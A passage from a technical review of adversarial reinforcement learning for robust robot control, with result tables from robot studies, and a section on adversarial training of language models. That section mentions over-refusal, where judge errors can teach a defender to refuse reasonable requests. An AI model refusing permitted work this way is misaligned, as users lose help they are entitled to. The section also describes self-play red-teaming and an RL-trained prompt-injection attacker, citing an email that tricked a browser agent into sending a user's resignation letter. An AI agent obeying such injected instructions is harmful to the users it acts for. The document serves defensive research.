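Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that an easier opponent gives less protection. QARL avoids a permanent loss of protection only if the temperature gets close to zero before training ends. When they limited each temperature shift too tightly, the adversary was still not fully rational at the end, and the agent was less robust. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a version of QARL had a higher success rate than RARL while a simulated four-legged robot was learning to avoid obstacles. We can learn only so much from this result, because a high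 return during training can also reflect a weak opponent.

### Rewarding damage relative to force

A force charge like the one in the linear model needs a price, and a bad price makes the adversary either harmless or overwhelming. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, remove the price by making the players compete over a ratio:

accumulated cost / accumulated squared force.

The adversary tries to raise this ratio and the protagonist tries to lower it. If the adversary doubles its force, the denominator quadruples, so the larger force raises the ratio only if it more than quadruples the cost. Lee and Lee call the method cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA).

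The protagonist's update uses only the cost and ignores the protagonist's effect on the denominator. This removes the incentive that ruined the linear controller at K = −6.6, where the protagonist could benefit from the force charge by keeping x large.

An adversary could also exploit the ratio by pushing ever more gently. Even an undisturbed pendulum has some cost because it starts slightly off balance, so the ratio grows without limit as the pushes shrink toward zero. In practice, CoDRA adds 1 to the quantities it divides by, which keeps the reward finite but still gives the adversary an incentive to push gently.

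Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two pendulums with 20 seeds. They replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force and measured the average cost, where lower is better:

| Test | RARL | CoDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, force 4 | 5.13 | 2.63 |
| Double pendulum, force 6 | 8.01 | 7.29 |
| Single pendulum, no force | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| Single pendulum, force 6 | 28.48 | 34.14 |

On the double pendulum, CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes at force 4, while the main alternatives fell in at least 54%. Its advantage nearly disappeared at force 6, which exceeds the training limit of 5. On the easier single pendulum, it did worse than RARL both with no force and at force 6.

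Lee and Lee also trained a policy against random pushes, a comparison missing from the 2017 study of RARL. On the double pendulum, training with random pushes gave lower costs than RARL at forces up to 2, although CoDRA's costs were lower still. On the single pendulum, it did worse than RARL, with a cost of 41.01 at force 6. A learned adversary is therefore not always better than random pushes, and its usefulness depends on how training limits it.

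These tests cannot show whether CoDRA gives up worst-case protection. As Lee and Lee point out, a constant force is not the most damaging disturbance, and the ratio provides no formal H-infinity guarantee. Training a new adversary against each frozen policy would test this more directly.

### Easing off when the robot is close to falling

RARL's adversary has every reason to keep attacking a robot that is already going down. The protagonist then spends much of its training in falls from which it can learn little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, discourage this by changing the adversary's reward to

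−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) is a risk score for the current state. For a two-legged walker, the score rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans too far or moves faster than 2. The adversary loses reward in risky states, so it has less reason to attack there or to drive the robot there. The designer chooses the risk measures and thresholds for each task.

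The full method, RACER, also changes how the players estimate future return. SAC trains two networks, called critics, to estimate it and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the return. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, which makes the lower one a severe underestimate. RACER penalizes large differences between them.

Wu and colleagues built RACER on QARL and tested it by training new adversaries against frozen policies. The average returns over five seeds, with standard deviations, were:

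| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, so the gentler training did not visibly weaken it against a new attacker. The evidence for an improvement is weak, especially on Hopper-Stand, where the standard deviation is as large as the average. QARL's advantage over RARL is also much less clear here than in Reddi and colleagues' tests, and QARL scores slightly lower than RARL on two of the four tasks.

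An adversary that weakens its attacks when the agent is close to falling could still teach the agent the wrong behavior. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge that no agent can cross if the adversary attacks at full strength. If the adversary always holds back on the bridge, the agent can learn to recover from small pushes but has less reason to take a safer route.

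Schott and colleagues scale each attack so that the agent can still recover a fraction α of the return at stake. (This α is unrelated to QARL's temperature.) For example, if the best possible return is 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 means the agent must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. They prove that if the worst attacks would wipe out all reward everywhere, the scaled attacks never change which route is best, so the agent learns to recover along the risky route but doesn't learn to avoid it.

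Under a more limited set of attacks, the agent can come to prefer the detour, roughly when its worst-case advantage exceeds α/(1 − α) times the reward it loses in normal conditions. With α = 0.3, a detour that normally loses 10 points has to save more than about 4.3 points in the worst case. Raising α restrains the adversary further and makes the agent less willing to give up reward for safety. Schott and colleagues' deep-learning experiments corrupt the agent's observations instead of applying forces, so they do not show how strongly this affects RACER. A direct test would give a robot a fast, precarious route and a slow, safe one, then let a new adversary attack at full strength on both.

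Some of the instability may come more from poor value estimates than from strong attacks. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept QARL's adversary but gave each player five critics instead of two. The players use the critics' average estimate plus a bonus for disagreement among the critics, and this bonus shrinks during training. Against new adversaries, UACER scored 96.6 on Hopper-Hop, compared with 9.4 for QARL and 14.3 for RARL. On Walker-Run it scored 342.0, compared with 299.9 for RACER, without penalizing the adversary for attacking a robot that is about to fall.

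## Transfer to real robots and adversarial training for AI safety

The 2017 study of RARL tested it only in simulation. Later researchers tested adversarially trained policies on legged robots, mostly using adversaries that differ from RARL's.

### Trials on physical robots

The clearest comparison comes from a humanoid. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained two walking policies for the Unitree G1, one with domain randomization and one against a learned adversary. Both kinds of training used the same types of disturbance with the same limits, so the trials tested whether it helps to let a learned policy choose the disturbances. The robot attempted each terrain 20 times with each policy:

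| Terrain | Domain randomization | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the policy trained by randomization in 64. Chance could explain the gaps on gravel, sand and grass, which are three or four attempts each, but is less likely to explain those on slopes and stairs. Another training run with either method might also produce a better or worse policy. In a separate test where the robot had to imitate a 48-second dance, it lost its balance after 26 seconds with the policy trained by randomization but completed the dance with the adversarially trained one.

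This adversary is based on RARL's idea, but it corrupts the robot's sensor readings, including the terrain map, and alters the joint commands and motor torques instead of pushing on the body. At each step it also chooses whether to attack, and each attack reduces its reward by a fixed amount. It is rewarded for making the robot tilt, shake or fall as well as for lowering the robot's reward, so the game is not zero-sum. Training starts from a policy that can already walk, which avoids many early falls.

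In simulation, an adversary that attacked at every step made the walking policy overcautious, and without disturbances it performed worse than the policy trained with randomization. Zhang, Cao and colleagues did not try this version on the robot, so it is unclear from the hardware results how much of the benefit comes from learning the adversary and how much from attacking selectively. The penalty for attacking also needs tuning. When it was too high, the adversary rarely attacked and the policy learned less from it.

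Domain randomization did better in an earlier comparison on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) replaced the second policy with a calculation. At each training step, the method estimates how strongly the predicted future return depends on each part of the robot's next state. It then assumes a range of errors, called an adversarial uncertainty set, with larger errors in the parts that affect the return more, and lowers the learning target by the damage these errors could do. The simulator's settings stay fixed throughout training.

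Each policy ran for 50 episodes on the real robot and was scored by its tenth-percentile return, which measures how badly the worse episodes went. In the standing task, an ordinary SAC policy failed to stand up, while the policy trained with the uncertainty set did about as well as in simulation, and this training could replace domain randomization. In the walking task, the ordinary policy hardly moved its legs. The policy trained with the uncertainty set moved all four legs, but domain randomization worked better.

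The randomized simulators varied the robot's mass from 10 to 14 kg, its motor strength by up to 20% either way and its sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker list the same ranges for the real robot. The uncertainty-set approach did not use this information, since its simulator had a 12 kg robot and no delay.

A learned adversary can also expose weaknesses in a controller that already works. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Their adversary could change the robot's speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and its orientation estimate by up to 3°, an error that the robot's real estimator nearly reaches on flat ground. An attack learned in simulation made both the simulated and the real robot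 lose their balance. When the researchers limited the orientation error to 2°, neither robot lost its balance.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation against a learned adversary 5% of the time and random disturbances otherwise. New adversaries could not bring down the retrained controller in simulation or on the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Its accuracy in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. The hardware results are demonstrations without success rates, so they confirm that the weakness was real but do not measure how reliably retraining removes it.

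Their simulations also show that a learned adversary can find failures that standard tests miss. On a simpler ANYmal controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack this controller with a joystick for five minutes each, and only three succeeded.

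Training against an adversary directly on hardware is riskier than in simulation. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a four-legged robot without a simulator, using virtual forces that its controller treated as real pushes. During debugging, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. LiRA reduces this risk by weakening the adversary when disturbances make the robot's motion too hard to predict. Early on, the robot tried to stay in place when pulled strongly and lost its balance, but after less than two hours of data collection it had learned to walk in the direction of the pull. Kobayashi did not test another method on the robot, so the demonstration does not show that LiRA is better than training with random forces.

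*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm et al., 2025) applies RARL's alternating, zero-sum game to small fixed-wing aircraft, but only in simulation. The adversary alters the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. The paper uses flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes, which gives the adversary's strength a firmer basis than a hand-picked force.

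After 500 rounds of training, the RARL controllers strayed 4.21 m from the intended path on average, compared with 4.94 m for controllers trained on random changes. After 100 rounds, RARL was worse, at 5.83 m against 4.76 m. The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so none of the learned controllers had trained against it. Marquis and colleagues trained four controllers for each condition and tested each one 1,000 times. They leave flight tests to future work.

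### What the adversary controls

In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained an opponent that chooses the simulator's settings for each episode instead of applying forces. It earns reward for settings that make the robot behave noticeably differently than it does in the standard simulator. In a simulated moon landing, for example, it chose weak engines more often once the policy had learned to handle strong ones. Mehta and colleagues also transferred policies to real robot arms and report that these behaved more consistently than policies trained with uniform randomization.

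In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) gave the adversary partial control over the protagonist's actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α at each step. In the other, the robot carries out a weighted average of the two players' actions, with weight α on the adversary's.

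*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATLA, which trains the two players in turns as RARL does, but its adversary changes what the protagonist observes. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the adversary controlled its own body in simulated two-player games. It often won by collapsing into strange postures that made its opponent stumble, rather than by physically overpowering it. The opponent did much better when it could not see the adversary's position.

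These adversaries interfere at different points between the robot's sensors and its next movement. Let s be the true state, μ the protagonist's policy and f the physics that determines the next state:

| What the adversary controls | Next state |
|---|---|
| A force b on the body | f(s, μ(s), b) |
| Part of the action, b | f(s, (1 − α)μ(s) + αb) |
| An error δ in the observation | f(s, μ(s + δ)) |
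| Another player's action c | f(s, μ(s), c) |

The first and last rows have the same form, but another player can affect the robot only through contact or what the robot sees. A policy that withstands forces may therefore still be confused by an opponent's unusual posture.

Forces and false observations can require opposite responses. Suppose a shove tilts a walking robot by 3°. Its sensors report the tilt, and a policy trained against shoves takes a step to recover. If the robot is upright but its sensors falsely report the same tilt, that step can throw it off balance. Training with false readings may teach the policy to ignore small tilts, which is a mistake when a shove has caused them.

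Testing each kind of disturbance separately can miss a weakness. The controller from the underground competition withstood every attack on its commands, its orientation estimate or its feet alone, within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, but it fell when adversaries combined any two of these. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, ATLA-SA lost more than half of its undisturbed score when several changes occurred together, which was more than it lost under any one of them alone.

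### Adversarial training of language models

AI safety researchers use a similar game to train language models to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had one model play both sides. It rewrote prompts as the attacker to draw out harmful answers, then answered them as the defender. A separate language model judged the answers and supplied the rewards.

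Liu and colleagues found that the attacker produced more varied attacks when the defender kept learning than when it stayed fixed, and that the defender became more robust on safety benchmarks than one trained against a fixed attacker. This parallels the argument for retraining RARL's adversary.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to a deployed product, a web browser with an AI agent that can act for the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find such instructions, then trained the agent to resist the attacks this attacker found. In one example, an email tricked the agent into sending the user's resignation letter. The article does not report a measured reduction in successful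 attacks.

Like RARL, these methods train one policy to find failures and another to avoid them. A robot designer can limit the adversary to 5 newtons or 3° of sensor error, but text has no comparable unit. A short, ordinary sentence can do more damage than a long, strange one, so length and the number of changed words are poor measures of an attack's strength.

The judge can also make errors. A physics simulator can check whether a robot's torso has hit the ground, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the attacker is rewarded for a false alarm and the defender may learn to refuse reasonable requests. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the defender is not penalized for it. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at the Nash equilibrium would give a safe answer to every prompt, but their proof counts an answer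 as safe if the judge does.

Marquis and colleagues use RARL by name, and *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) explicitly extends it. The language-model methods resemble RARL, but their closer ancestor is automated red teaming, in which one model searches for another's failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already used reinforcement learning to train language models to do this. RARL is best seen as an earlier example of the same general idea, and its results on walking robots are not evidence of how well the idea works for text.

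### Failures that the return can hide

RARL trains its adversary to lower the reward the designer has written, which may not measure the failure that matters. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary with the negative of an ANYmal controller's reward, as RARL does, the adversary failed to make the robot fall. Most of the controller's reward was for things like walking at the right speed and keeping joint torques low. The adversary learned to make the robot walk badly, because bad walking kept adding penalties while a fall gave a reward of zero. It made the robot fall once they rewarded it for falls and for warning signs such as a shaking body.

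Another limit is that a controller may withstand every attack its adversary can find and still be vulnerable to attacks the designer did not let the adversary make. In one simulation, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction, then retrained the controller to withstand those pushes. A new adversary that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing in the direction the first adversary could not.

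Rare catastrophes can also have little effect on an average. Suppose a car earns a return of 100 in 99 episodes and crashes in the hundredth, for a return of −1,000. Its average return is 89, slightly higher than that of a more careful car that earns 88 every time. An adversary makes crashes more common during training, but RARL's protagonist still maximizes its average return against that adversary.

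Pan and colleagues addressed this by making the protagonist avoid uncertainty and the adversary seek it. Ten neural-network estimates, Q₁ to Q₁₀, predict the future return of each action. The protagonist chooses actions by

Q(s, a) − λ Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q₁₀(s, a)],

where Var is the variance of the ten estimates and λ = 0.1. The adversary estimates its own return in the same way but adds the variance term, so it prefers actions whose outcome is uncertain.

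They tested this on a simulated racing car. The protagonist first drove alone for 550,000 steps, because it could not earn any reward if the adversary was present from the start. The adversary then took over the controls for one step after every ten. Damaging the car or getting stuck cost 2.5, much more than the car could earn in a step of normal driving. The table gives the average penalty per episode from such events, where values closer to zero are better:

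| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions and variance term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Learned adversary and variance term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against the learned adversary, the variance term barely helped the car trained with random actions. Combined with adversarial training, it cut the average penalty from 1.0 to 0.1, the equivalent of one penalty of 2.5 every 25 episodes. These figures average each method's best results on a single simulated track, so they probably overstate how well all the methods perform.

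The variance measures disagreement among the ten estimates, not the risk of a crash. If no training episode contained a certain kind of crash, all ten estimates could wrongly agree that an action is safe. The adversary produces crashes to learn from, but only those it can cause by taking over the controls.

Even this method requires the catastrophe to appear in the reward. Chen and colleagues studied a case where a safety limit was left out of the reward, using a simulated Franka robot arm that opens a drawer. They recorded a separate cost for the arm's joint limits and set a budget for each episode. A policy trained with PPO and domain randomization reached 99.6% performance but exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR, which also penalizes the policy when its models' predictions of what will happen next differ, performed equally well and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

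Chen and colleagues did not test RARL on this task. With the same reward, though, RARL's adversary would have gained nothing by pushing the arm toward its joint limits unless that also made the drawer harder to open.
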